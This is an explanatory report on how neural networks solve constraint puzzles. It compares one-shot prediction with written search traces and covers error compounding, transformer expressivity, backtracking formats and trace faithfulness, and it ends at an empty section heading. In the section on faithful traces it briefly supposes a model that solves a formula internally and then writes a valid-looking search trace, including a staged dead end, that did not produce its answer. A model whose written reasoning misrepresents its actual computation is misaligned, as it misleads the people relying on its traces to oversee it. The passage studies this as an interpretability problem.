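# One-shot prediction and step-by-step search traces: error recovery and interpretability

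## What do one-shot prediction and search traces look like?

A neural network can solve a puzzle, planning task or logic problem by one-shot prediction or by written search. In one-shot prediction, the network outputs every part of the answer at once. A network that uses written search first records its attempts, including wrong turns, and ends the record with the answer. Researchers have compared the two methods mostly on small closed problems, such as Sudoku, mazes and the number game Countdown, because a short program can check any answer.

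Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, argue for written search by way of two complaints about the alternative. Their targets are earlier neural Sudoku solvers: a 2011 system built on Hopfield networks, the Recurrent Relational Network of 2018 and the Recurrent Transformer of 2023. All of these, on their account, follow a "direct solution approach", in which the network tries to predict the whole finished grid in a single forward pass, that is, in one run of the puzzle through its layers. The first complaint is that such a network has "no mechanism for error recovery", so a wrong grid tends to stay wrong. The second is opacity. People solve puzzles in steps and can point to the steps, whereas these networks "do not expose their intermediate decision-making", which makes their behaviour hard to interpret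 or trust. (The description is a little rough on the Recurrent Relational Network, which passes messages between the cells in several rounds. Those rounds leave room for some revision before any grid comes out.)

They address both complaints by training a model to write out guesses and backtrack from the ones that fail. The two complaints still need different evidence. Error recovery is an ability, and the number of puzzles a model solves partly measures it. Opacity concerns what an outsider can learn from the output, and even a perfect Sudoku score would not show this. A model might also recover from its errors in a form nobody can read, or write legible steps but be unable to undo any of them.

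### Constraint problems and search

A Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid with some digits filled in. The solver has to complete it so that each row, each column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Sudoku is a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of unknowns, the values they may take, and rules about which values can go together. Logical satisfiability (SAT) is the most basic problem of this kind. Its unknowns are variables that are either true or false, and its rules are clauses such as (a or not b). A clause holds if at least one of its terms is true, and a solution has to make every clause hold.

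*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) studies the version with three terms per clause. This version is NP-complete, as is Sudoku when the grid can be any size. Nobody knows a method that solves every large instance of these problems quickly, but a proposed answer can be checked quickly. A procedure that checks answers is called a verifier, and it can reject a partial solution as well as a complete one.

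A solver makes two kinds of move, rule propagation and guessing. Rule propagation fills in whatever the rules already force. If only one digit can legally go in a Sudoku cell, the solver enters it; if all but one of the terms in a clause are false, the last must be true. When nothing more follows from the rules, the solver guesses. In depth-first search, it follows each guess to the end before trying an alternative. It reaches either a solution or a dead end, which is a partial solution that breaks a rule or cannot be completed. At a dead end, the solver backtracks, which means it returns to an earlier choice and tries another option. The classic procedure of this kind for SAT is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Pan and colleagues base their traces on it, and Giannoulis and colleagues describe their own scheme as similar to it.

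Plenty of calculations have many steps without being searches. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, draw the line with a short formalism. Starting from an input x, a search passes through states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

and stops at the first k for which a test H(x, sₖ) reports that the goal is reached. What makes it a search is that the choice of each step f and the stopping point k both depend on the states along the way. A recipe with a thousand fixed steps does not qualify.

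A one-shot predictor produces its whole answer in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. In the loop that Pan and colleagues describe, a language model instead makes one forward pass to choose the next token (a word, number or symbol from a fixed vocabulary), appends it to the input, and repeats until it produces a stop token. Each token therefore gets its own pass, which takes everything written so far as input. The loop never erases a token, but the model can backtrack in writing by producing a later token that marks an earlier one as void.

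### One formula in three formats

Take a formula with three variables and four clauses:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not b or not c)

At the start, every clause has two open terms, so propagation yields nothing and the solver must guess. If it tries a = false, the first clause forces b = true, which breaks the second clause because a and "not b" are both false. The solver then goes back and sets a = true. This satisfies the first two clauses, the third forces c = true, and the fourth then forces b = false. This is the only one of the eight possible assignments that satisfies every clause.

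A network could present the result in any of these forms:

| Format | Output |
|---|---|
| One-shot output | a = true, b = false, c = true (all at once) |
| Solution-only sequence | a = true; c = true; b = false |
| Search trace | guess a = false; forced b = true; dead end at (a or not b); return to a; a = true; forced c = true; forced b = false; all clauses hold |

The order of the variables is only a matter of layout in the one-shot output, but it reflects the reasoning in the solution-only sequence, since c follows from a, and b from c. The solution-only sequence still doesn't show why a must be true. The reason is that a = false leads to a dead end, which appears only in the search trace.

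The first two clauses together require a, whatever b is, so a solver that could combine them would not need to guess here. A solver that relies on propagation does, because propagation processes one clause at a time and misses what two clauses jointly imply. Whether a step is a guess therefore depends on the rules available to the solver. The same holds in Sudoku. Giannoulis and colleagues give their solver only the most elementary filling rules and leave the rest to guessing. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, give theirs seven strategies that human players use and keep only the puzzles those strategies can finish, so their solver never needs to guess.

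The example also fits the formalism of Nwadike and colleagues. With the partial assignment as the state, the search above passes through six states: a false; a false and b true; the empty assignment again; a true; a and c true; and the solution. Now swap "a" and "not a" throughout the formula. The same procedure, still trying false first, guesses correctly and finishes in three. Two formulas of identical size thus need searches of different length, and the solver finds out which only by running. (With two terms per clause both are easy problems for a computer, so they illustrate the formats and nothing about difficulty.)

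Training data from published experiments have the same shape but are longer. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) includes a game of Countdown in which the player must use arithmetic to reach 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, using each number once. The correct path has three operations: 96 − 78 = 18, then 22 / 11 = 2, then 18 − 2 = 16. The search trace begins with the same subtraction but continues with 22 − 11 = 11, which leads to 7 and 29. It then backs up and tries 18 − 11 = 7, which leads to 15 and 29. It reaches the division after these four failures. Four starting numbers allow 1,152 paths, so this search found the answer early by luck.

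Qin and colleagues make the shorter sequence by pruning the search trace down to the moves that turned out to be right. In their Sudoku data, the full trace labels each guess and lists the candidates, so a reader can see that one cell could take 3 or 9, that 3 was tried first, and that it failed. The pruned sequence gives the cell as 9, in the same notation as the cells that the rules had forced. This matters for the opacity complaint because a reader can't tell a guess from a deduction.

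Sequences without guesses can leave out just as much. Of the seven strategies that Shah and colleagues use, only two put a digit in a cell. The other five eliminate candidates. The training sequences contain only cells and values, so several eliminations may go unrecorded between one entry and the next.

Search traces also have gaps. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote Countdown searches as flat strings of text. They decided to include the current state, the goal, the choice of what to explore, returns to earlier states and checks against the goal. They left out the heuristic (the rough estimate of distance from the goal that steers the search) and the rule for discarding branches that look hopeless, so the traces record what the solver tried, in order, but not why it tried one thing before another.

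*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite choice for mazes. It uses A\*, an algorithm that always continues from the candidate cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Each line of the trace adds a cell to the list of candidates or moves it to the list of finished cells, and gives both distances. The trace for a 3 × 3 maze with a four-cell path has nine lines, and the search never reaches one of the candidates. A\* has no explicit backtracking step, so when a route stops looking good, the next line is just about a cell elsewhere in the maze.

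### Two meanings of "direct solution"

The phrase "direct solution" has caused some confusion in this literature because it refers to two kinds of model. Giannoulis and colleagues use it for a network that predicts all the cells in one forward pass. Qin and colleagues use it for a model that writes the correct path token by token, with a new forward pass for each token. Results about one may not apply to the other. In particular, Qin and colleagues let their model draw n independent answers and count a success if any of them is right. This is best-of-n sampling, in which a verifier picks out a correct answer, and it lets the system succeed despite a failed attempt without revising that attempt.

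This report distinguishes three kinds of model. A one-shot predictor outputs every part of the solution at once, in a single run, and cannot change any part afterwards. A solution-only model (Lehnert and colleagues' term) outputs token by token, but only the solution or the correct path to it. A search-trace model outputs the steps of a search in order, including guesses, dead ends and backtracking, before or while it gives the solution.

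| Term | Names in the papers |
|---|---|
| One-shot predictor | "direct solution" in Giannoulis and colleagues |
| Solution-only model | "direct solution model" in Qin and colleagues; "optimal paths" in Gandhi and colleagues; "solution-only model" in Lehnert and colleagues |
| Search-trace model | "backtracking model" in Qin and colleagues; "stream of search" in Gandhi and colleagues; "search-augmented model" in Lehnert and colleagues |

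The border between the first two rows is less sharp than the table suggests. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues had a model fill in Sudoku cells in a fixed order, from the top left to the bottom right. The model makes a new forward pass for each cell and can use the cells it has already written, so their remark that this amounts to knowing every value in a single pass is not strictly true. But the top-left cell may be the hardest on the board, and the model must get it right before it has written anything that would help. The model is solution-only in form, but on its first cells it faces most of the difficulty that a one-shot predictor does. A solver that picks its own order can begin with the easy cells.

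### Readable, valid and faithful traces

The opacity complaint depends on what "interpret" means, and a written trace can be open to interpretation in at least three ways.

How easily a person can follow a trace depends partly on its notation and length. Giannoulis and colleagues print an example of the traces that their generator program writes as training data, for a SAT problem with 25 variables. It consists of signed integers and a few letter codes, which are meaningless without a key. The key makes it clear that the program made six guesses and met no dead end. Gandhi and colleagues kept to Countdown games with four numbers partly because a search over five can run to 60,000 tokens. A program can check a trace that long, but few people would want to read it.

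For Nwadike and colleagues, a valid trace has steps that are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on A\* traces for mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, they apply a stricter standard and check whether a trace follows the exact semantics of the algorithm. A trace can meet the first standard but not the second. If the stated procedure is to try false first, a trace of the formula above that starts with a = true makes no logical error but departs from the procedure. The stricter standard is more useful for search traces, so here a valid trace is one in which every step is a legal step of the stated procedure on the given problem. A model can write an illegal step and still finish on the right values, so a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace.

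A faithful trace reports the computation that produced the answer. With only eight assignments to choose from, a network could plausibly learn to solve three-variable formulas within its first forward pass. If it has also learned that its output should look like a search, it may write the trace in the table above, including the dead end. Every step would be valid and readable, but those steps would not have produced the answer. A trace can also be faithful but invalid. A model that misreads the second clause as (a or b) may write a = false, b = true, c = false and stop. Its trace is invalid and its answer is wrong, but the trace may report exactly what the model did, in which case it is more helpful than the first trace for finding the fault.

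A reader with a checker can judge a trace's validity and readability from the text, but testing its faithfulness requires an intervention. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence about the computation that produced the answer. This test is harder to interpret for search traces, because a model that recovers well from errors may catch the planted one, backtrack and reach the original answer. A model that ignores its own trace would give the same answer, so one also has to check whether the continuation responds to the change.

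Giannoulis and colleagues do not say which of the three they mean. They complain that one-shot networks fail to expose their decision-making, which seems to be a demand for faithfulness, because a legible account of some other computation would not expose it. Their experiments measure solved boards, the number of guesses, and correct application of the rules, which bears on validity. They do not test whether the written search produced the answer.

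## Why can a one-shot predictor not correct its own mistakes?

Three features of a one-shot predictor hinder correction: no later step takes its output as input, it predicts the parts of the answer separately, and it uses the same amount of computation on every problem. Each has a different remedy, so a network can be free of one and still have the others.

### No step reads the output

A one-shot predictor outputs its Sudoku grid and stops, so it can't correct a mistake such as two 7s in one row, even though the mistake is easy to spot in the finished grid. Its middle layers may hold a draft that later layers adjust, but no layer can revise the final output.

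An outside verifier can reject the grid, but this alone doesn't help much, because a network that always outputs its most likely digits will return the same grid for the same puzzle. Getting a different grid requires changing the input or sampling the digits at random, and either way the network makes a new attempt rather than repairing the rejected grid.

### Separate predictions can clash

The last layer of a one-shot predictor typically gives a probability for every possible value of each unknown, and the network outputs the most likely one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Neighborhood Search meets Iterative Neural Constraint Heuristics*, call this rule greedy decoding. They use it in a solver that works on "complete but potentially infeasible" assignments, in which every variable has a value but the values may violate the constraints.

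The earlier three-variable formula, with the clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c), shows how that can happen. Suppose that a network's computation has left three candidates open:

| a, b, c | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true, false, true | 0.4 | satisfies every clause |
| false, false, false | 0.3 | breaks (a or b) |
| false, true, true | 0.3 | breaks (a or not b) and (not b or not c) |

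The most likely complete answer is the correct one. But both wrong candidates make a false, so a is false with probability 0.6. Similarly, b is false with probability 0.7, and c is true with probability 0.7. The network picks the more likely value for each variable and outputs false, false, true, which is none of the three candidates and breaks the first clause. Drawing each variable separately at random from these probabilities works little better. It produces the solution about 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7), half the 40% that the network gave the solution as a whole. Both methods do poorly because the separate probabilities don't show which values go together.

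The clash arises only when the network's predictions are uncertain. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so a network that had fully solved it would give every correct digit a probability of 1, and the cells would agree. A clash on such a puzzle means the computation is unfinished. When a problem has several solutions, the outputs can clash even if the network has computed them all. For example, if the only rule is that exactly one of a and b is true, a network can correctly compute both solutions, give each a probability of 0.5, and still output true for both variables.

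### Good cells and bad boards

A Sudoku solution is wrong if even one digit is wrong, so a small error rate per cell leads to a much larger error rate per board. A Sudoku with 26 clues has 55 blank cells. If a network fills each blank cell with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it solves 0.99⁵⁵ of these boards, or about 58%.

Errors on a board are not independent, though. A misplaced digit tends to displace another, and hard puzzles have more errors than easy ones. Accuracy per cell is therefore a poor guide to the number of solved puzzles, which also depends on how the errors are spread across boards. At 99% accuracy, the average board has 0.55 wrong cells. If every faulty board had just one wrong cell, 45% of boards would be complete. If every faulty board had five wrong cells, 89% would be complete, and if all 55 cells were wrong on every faulty board, 99% would be complete.

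The gap can be very wide. Giannoulis and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded, on random Sudokus. GPT-4o got 44.62% of cells right and DeepSeek-R1 41.48%, but none of the five completed a single board. (These models write token by token, so the result illustrates the scoring and is no evidence about one-shot prediction.)

### A fixed amount of computation

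A solver that searches can keep going when a problem turns out to be hard, but one-shot prediction has what Xu and colleagues call "a fixed per-instance computational budget", which does not adapt to the problem's size or difficulty.

Most of the theory about this limit concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in which each layer lets every position in a text draw on other positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Theorists compare a transformer to a circuit of logic gates and ask which yes-or-no questions it can answer as the input length n grows. The important class is TC⁰, the set of questions that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can answer using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates with any number of inputs. To place a transformer in this class, theorists build a small circuit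 for each operation in a layer and stack the layers. Since the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, neither does the depth of the circuit. The argument assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision.

Some fairly ordinary problems probably lie outside TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) list simulating finite-state machines, deciding whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another, and deciding whether Horn clauses (clauses with at most one un-negated variable) can be satisfied. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so these limits rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

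The picture changes if the transformer can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | everything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

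Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps, and later work tightened their bound for log n steps to the one shown. The positive results need an idealised transformer. It spreads its attention evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, each position attends only to earlier ones, and it can normalise selected parts of its internal state. The upper limits hold without these idealisations.

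In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by generating one token per machine step. It never stores the tape. To read the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded head movements, finds the last time the head was in the same place, and looks up what the machine wrote then. A later entry therefore overrides an earlier one at the same position, even though the earlier one remains in the token sequence.

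Other work supports the view that written steps are a resource, like time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that once a transformer has at least n steps, even raising the number from n to n^1.01 lets it solve problems it could not solve before. Their proof adds a few assumptions about the model to those of Merrill and Sabharwal but needs no unproven conjecture about complexity classes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers of constant precision and adds experiments on four arithmetic problems. On the three that are inherently serial, the transformers could express the right function only with written steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes longer outputs as extra depth. A network can also gain depth by repeating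 its layers. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), about log n repetitions probably take it beyond TC⁰ without any written steps.

These arguments concern the need for serial computation, not search. For example, rule propagation alone can decide whether a set of Horn clauses is satisfiable. Every variable starts false and becomes true only when a clause forces it. This involves no guesses or dead ends, but it can take a long chain of deductions. The problem is among the hardest in P and probably beyond a transformer that answers at once. A solution-only model that wrote down each forced value in order would benefit from its written steps without ever backtracking.

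The theorems also don't guarantee success on the problems where search is most needed. General Sudoku and satisfiability are NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no polynomial number of written steps is enough for every instance, with or without backtracking. Because the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, they don't rule out a one-shot network that solves every 9 × 9 grid. They also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, which training may never find. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central challenge for the field. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) comes closer to the question by isolating depth-first search with an explicit stack and backtracking. It proves a lower bound for one-layer transformers and a matching upper bound for two layers.

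### A model that reads its own output

A solution-only model escapes part of the trouble because each token it writes becomes input for the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, begin with the usual defence of such models, the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, r₂, …, r_L) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ given r₁) × … × P(r_L given all earlier tokens)

Any distribution over whole answers can take this form, so a good enough next-token predictor can represent which values go together. In the three-variable example, a model that writes a, then b, then c will never output false, false, true, because c = true has probability zero once a and b are both false.

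It can still get the answer wrong if it picks the most likely value each time. It would begin with a = false, which has probability 0.6, and this rules out the only solution. If it began with b instead, the same probabilities would lead it to write b = false, then a = true (0.4 out of the remaining 0.7), then c = true, which is correct.

Suppose the model has written a = false and b = true. This violates the second clause, and the model's input contains everything needed to detect the violation. But the model was never trained on what to do next. In teacher-forcing, the usual training method, it learns to predict each token of a correct solution from the correct tokens before it. It never has to continue from an error, and solution-only data contains no examples of retracting an earlier token. Gandhi and colleagues make the same criticism about language models in general, which they say "are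 rarely shown fruitful mistakes".

### Must errors compound?

Many authors argue that errors in token-by-token output must compound. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's minimal version of the argument, a model that errs with probability ε at each step reproduces a unique correct answer of length L with probability of about (1 − ε)^L. At a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%.

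Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the argument doesn't require errors to be independent. Its ε is the chance of an error given that everything so far is right, and the chain rule allows such conditional chances to be multiplied without assuming independence. The version therefore isn't affected by the common objection that errors aren't independent, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes by saying that errors "cluster rather than scatter". The Sudoku estimate of 58% did need independence, because the 99% there was an overall rate for each cell. Independence is sometimes a fair description, though. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions, typically of 75 digits, and the mistakes that language models make at one kind of column, which it calls a close carry. For some models, the number of correct close carries before the first error fitted a series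 of independent coin flips.

A better objection is that ε need not stay constant. Arbuzov and colleagues divide tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and a remainder that the nearby text nearly determines:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Unequal error rates don't help by themselves, because for a given average rate, the product is largest when all the rates are equal. The gain depends on their further hypothesis that k grows more slowly than the length n, or stops growing. They support it with other people's measurements on ordinary prose, where about 5% to 10% of tokens are key, but acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to any benchmark. In a Sudoku solution, the key tokens could be the cells that need a guess or a long deduction. Whether k then levels off depends on the puzzles. The opposite claim, that errors become more likely as reasoning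 gets longer, is no better supported. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives an exponential fall in correct answers from an error law that it proposes as a hypothesis.

The assumption that matters most is that an error is permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds it into the analysis by measuring the distance between the output and the right answer in such a way that later tokens can never reduce it. *Faith and Fate* (2023) is more flexible. Its proof lets a model that has gone wrong return to a correct state by chance, with probability at most c per step. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

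sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

and over a long run this tends to at most c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and no recovery, success falls to zero. A recovery rate of one in a thousand gives a limit of 9%, and a rate of one half gives 98%. The proof treats c as luck, and therefore small. But the same formula is a good argument for training a model to recover, since a modest ability to do so matters more than a further cut in an already low error rate.

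Bachmann and Nagarajan describe snowballing as a failure to carry out a plan that the model may well have learned. They note that a wrapper program that verifies each step and backtracks could still recover that plan.

### When the first token is the hard one

No wrapper can help if the model never learned the plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan show how a model can fail to learn it, using a puzzle designed to be easy. Several paths of equal length lead out from the start, a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model sees the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write the path from start to goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must know which path ends at the goal before it has written any of it. Tracing the path backwards from the goal involves no choices.

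They trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 such graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, the models were right about 1/d of the time, no better than choosing a path at random. They attribute this failure to teacher-forcing, which shows the model the correct path so far, so it can predict each later node by looking up the next connection. The model soon learns this shortcut, and then only the first node still provides a training signal about the goal, which is too little to learn from. To test this, they gave the models a randomly chosen first node. In nearly all settings, the models followed the path from that node to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

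Gandhi and colleagues trace both snowballing and poor lookahead to a limited ability to search and backtrack. This experiment doesn't fit their explanation of poor lookahead well. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models to write the path in reverse, performance rose sharply without any search or backtracking. Their second remedy is a bigger problem for the case against one-shot prediction, because the model predicted the whole path at once and could not revise it. They replaced the correct earlier tokens with uninformative placeholders, so the model had to work from the graph alone and could not use those tokens as a shortcut. In most settings, the models could not even fit the training data. With some of the easier types of graph, however, they learned to solve new examples, including the first step that models trained token by token had failed to learn.

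### What recovery requires

To recover from a mistake, a solver has to detect the fault, keep track of untried alternatives and be able to change a choice. In the three-variable search, the solver detects that a = false and b = true break the second clause, still has a = true to try, and can replace the value of a. The operations that Gandhi and colleagues list for their search language include counterparts to these requirements, namely a check against the goal, a queue of unexplored states and a move back to an earlier state. The goal check is a loose match for fault detection because it only detects success, while a Sudoku solver also has to recognise when a half-filled grid cannot be completed.

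A model can keep alternatives open without storing a list of them. In a second experiment, Giannoulis and colleagues allowed their model one guess per attempt. If the guess didn't lead to a solution, the model restarted the puzzle with no memory of the failure and drew another guess at random. It solved 99.8% of random Sudokus. The alternatives remained available in the probabilities from which the model drew, but it could repeat a guess that had already failed. The method also relies on the fact that simple rules can solve nearly all of these puzzles after one well-chosen guess.

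A solver can change an earlier choice if an outside procedure reopens it or if the answer format allows backtracking. Xu and colleagues use an outside loop that unassigns some of the variables in a finished answer and has the network fill them in again. A search trace contains tokens that send the solver back to an earlier choice. A solution-only model has neither the loop nor the tokens, so even if it detects that a = false was a mistake, it has no way to record that in its answer.

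## How does a search trace let a model undo a mistake?

When a search-trace model backtracks, everything it wrote earlier stays in its input, so it has to learn which parts no longer apply.

### A Sudoku transcript, token by token

Giannoulis and colleagues trained their model on transcripts from a program that solves Sudokus by depth-first search. Each move is a single token, a three-digit number that gives the row, the column and the digit, so 463 puts a 3 in row 4, column 6. (Shah and colleagues spend three tokens on each cell, which makes their sequences three times as long.) With invented digits, a transcript with one wrong guess runs as follows:

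| Stage | Tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Given cells | 115 182 … | one token for each clue |
| Start | s | the puzzle ends and the solution begins |
| Rule-based fills | 137 954 … | moves that the rules force |
| Rules end | r | the rules force nothing more |
| Guess level | 1 | one guess is now active |
| Guess | 463 | try 3 in row 4, column 6 |
| Rule-based fills | 481 527 … | consequences of the guess |
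| Dead end | d | some cell has no legal digit left |
| New guess | 469 | try 9 in the same cell |
| Rule-based fills | 484 … | consequences of the new guess |
| End | e | the board is full |

The solver's elementary rules fill a cell if only one digit can go there, and place a digit if only one cell in a row, column or box can take it. If the rules again can't fill any more cells after a guess, the transcript continues with another r, the number 2 and a second guess.

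After a dead end, the search tries another candidate in the same cell, because that cell needs a value. If 3 fails and 9 is the only other candidate, then 9 must be right, provided that any earlier guesses were right. If every candidate fails, an earlier guess was wrong and the search has to go back further.

### A loss with several right answers

At most points in a transcript, the rules force several cells at once and their order doesn't matter. Ordinary next-token training would still treat the one move that the program happened to write as correct and all the others as errors. Giannoulis and colleagues instead add up the loss over the set S of all valid next tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i:

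loss = −Σ log pᵢ, summed over every i in S

With three valid moves, this loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 1/3. The model can therefore learn which moves are legal without learning how the program orders them. Models trained with the ordinary loss also reached high accuracy on the rules, but took longer.

Imitating a search has a drawback, which the authors point out themselves: the transcripts contain failed guesses, so the model learns to produce failed guesses. For their second experiment, in which the model makes one guess and restarts if it fails, they trained only on attempts that contained a successful guess. They also changed the loss. S now contains the "backdoors", the guesses after which the simple rules finish the puzzle, and the loss is

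loss = 1 / Σ pᵢ, summed over every i in S

This is the expected number of attempts, since each attempt draws a fresh guess and succeeds with probability Σ pᵢ.

The two losses can lead to very different behaviour when a model can't tell similar puzzles apart. Suppose there are 100 possible guesses. In two-thirds of the puzzles, any of the first 99 works, and in the remaining third, only the last one does. (This example is from the paper's appendix, with a number filled in.) The summed loss spreads probability according to how often each guess works, so it gives the last guess a probability of 1/199, and the average number of attempts is about 67. The second loss only requires one good option for each kind of puzzle, so it gives the last guess a probability of about 0.41, and the average falls to 1.9. In practice, training minimises the logarithm of the second loss, which would give an average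 of 2.0 here. The gain on real Sudokus was smaller, with a median of 1.5 guesses against 2.2.

### Which checks does the model make itself?

The verifier in Giannoulis and colleagues' method seems to be used for generating training transcripts, although their phrase "continuously relying on the verifier" suggests a program that watches the model as it writes. Their appendix lists the functions that a user must supply to apply the method to a new problem. These functions find the moves that the rules force, list the possible guesses, offer alternatives when a guess fails, apply a move to a partial solution, and test whether the solution is complete or contains errors. All of them belong to the library that generates the transcripts.

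To solve a puzzle, the trained model receives the clues and the start token. The authors describe no checker at this stage and say that the model works without external tools. The model therefore predicts the tokens r, d and e as it does any others. It has to determine without help that no rule applies any more, that a cell has no legal digit left, or that the board is full, and it can be wrong about each. Outside code only reads off the answer and enforces a maximum length.

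### How can text that only grows retract anything?

The transcript in the table fills row 4, column 8 twice, first with 1 and then with 4. To read off the answer, Giannoulis and colleagues take the last value the model wrote for each cell. This works for any correct and finished transcript, because a failed branch fills only cells that were empty when it began, and the successful branch must later fill all of those cells again to complete the board. But if the model reaches the length limit soon after abandoning a branch, the last values in the unfinished transcript may mix digits from two branches.

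During the search, a cell's latest entry may no longer be valid. Just after the model writes 469, the latest entry for row 4, column 8 is still 481. But that entry followed from the failed guess, so the cell is empty again, and only the d written afterwards shows this. Keeping track of which entries are valid is harder with several active guesses. A dead end at level 2 voids the entries since the second guess but not those at level 1. If every digit in the second cell fails, the first guess and everything that followed from it also become void. Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation is simpler in this respect, because its latest entry for a position always holds.

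A model that can only append text cannot restore its memory to an earlier state, as a backtracking program does. Its search still amounts to backtracking if it ignores its void entries completely, because its next move is then the same as if they had never existed. The format makes this possible but does not guarantee it, so the model has to learn it in training. The void entries also take up room in a context of limited length, but they have some use, since the failure of 3 leads the model to try 9.

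### Writing the state out again

A trace can lighten the bookkeeping by restating where the search stands. The "stream of search" format does this. Gandhi and colleagues define a vocabulary of operations from which one can build many search algorithms, and then choose which of them to write into the trace:

| Operation | Meaning | In the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | the state under exploration | written |
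| Goal state | the target | written |
| Exploration choice | which state to explore next | written |
| Backtracking | a move between states already explored | written |
| Goal check | whether the current state is the goal | written |
| Heuristic | estimated distance to the goal | implicit |
| Pruning | discarding states that look hopeless | implicit |
| State queue | states not yet explored | not specified |
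| State expansion | generating a neighbouring state | not specified |

The researchers deliberately left some operations out of the written trace. They expect a model to form its own internal version of these operations, which further training can improve, and to carry out the written ones as steps in its text.

Backtracking has a wider meaning here than in the Sudoku transcript. It covers any jump to a state the search has already explored, including the jumps in a breadth-first search. That search works through all the options at one depth before going deeper, so it may leave a branch that is still promising. After a jump, the trace gives the new state, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from earlier tokens. This takes few tokens in Countdown, where a state is at most four numbers and a target. A Sudoku board has 81 cells, and the transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues never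 restate it.

The stream-of-search model also has to do its own arithmetic to work out what each move leads to, whereas an ordinary search program relies on code for this. The model makes about two arithmetic errors per trace.

### Cutting failed branches out of the context

A program can also delete what the model has retracted. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) presents Pyligent, a framework in which a language model has three possible actions: add a numbered step, finish, or backtrack to an earlier step by giving its number. When the model backtracks, the surrounding software checks that the number is valid and removes everything after that step from the context, so the model continues without the failed branch in its text. This directly answers the sceptic's objection because it comes close to restoring an earlier memory.

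Cutting a failed branch also creates a problem, because a model that no longer has a record of its failure may repeat it. Beresnev and colleagues therefore have the software insert a short note after the cut, summarizing the abandoned branch and why it failed. The model never has to write these notes, but it trains on examples of how to continue after one. On 4 × 4 Sudokus, where each step contains the whole grid, models with notes solved noticeably more puzzles than models without them.

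To undo a mistake, a model has to decide how far back to go, unless a rule determines this, as in the Sudoku transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues. Ideally it returns to the latest step from which a solution is still possible. If it doesn't go back that far, it stays on a branch that has no solution, and if it goes back further, it discards correct steps. Beresnev and colleagues call a backtrack perfect if it returns to the last correct step before the first wrong one. In a task where the model explores a hidden graph, 47.7% of its backtracks were perfect. In Blocks World, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, only 14.4% were. More practice on failed branches usually improved the backtracks on 4 × 4 Sudoku but tended to lower the number of puzzles solved, so choosing the right place to return to is only part of recovery.

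The one-guess variant of Giannoulis and colleagues discards the most, since it deletes the entire attempt and keeps no note. Whenever the model is about to guess, the software also temporarily adds 81 tokens, one for each cell, which are trained to predict the correct digits in a single forward pass. The model uses these tokens to help choose its guess, and the software then removes them. Each guess in this trial-and-error system therefore draws on a one-shot prediction of the whole board.

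### Does the record of the search mislead the model?

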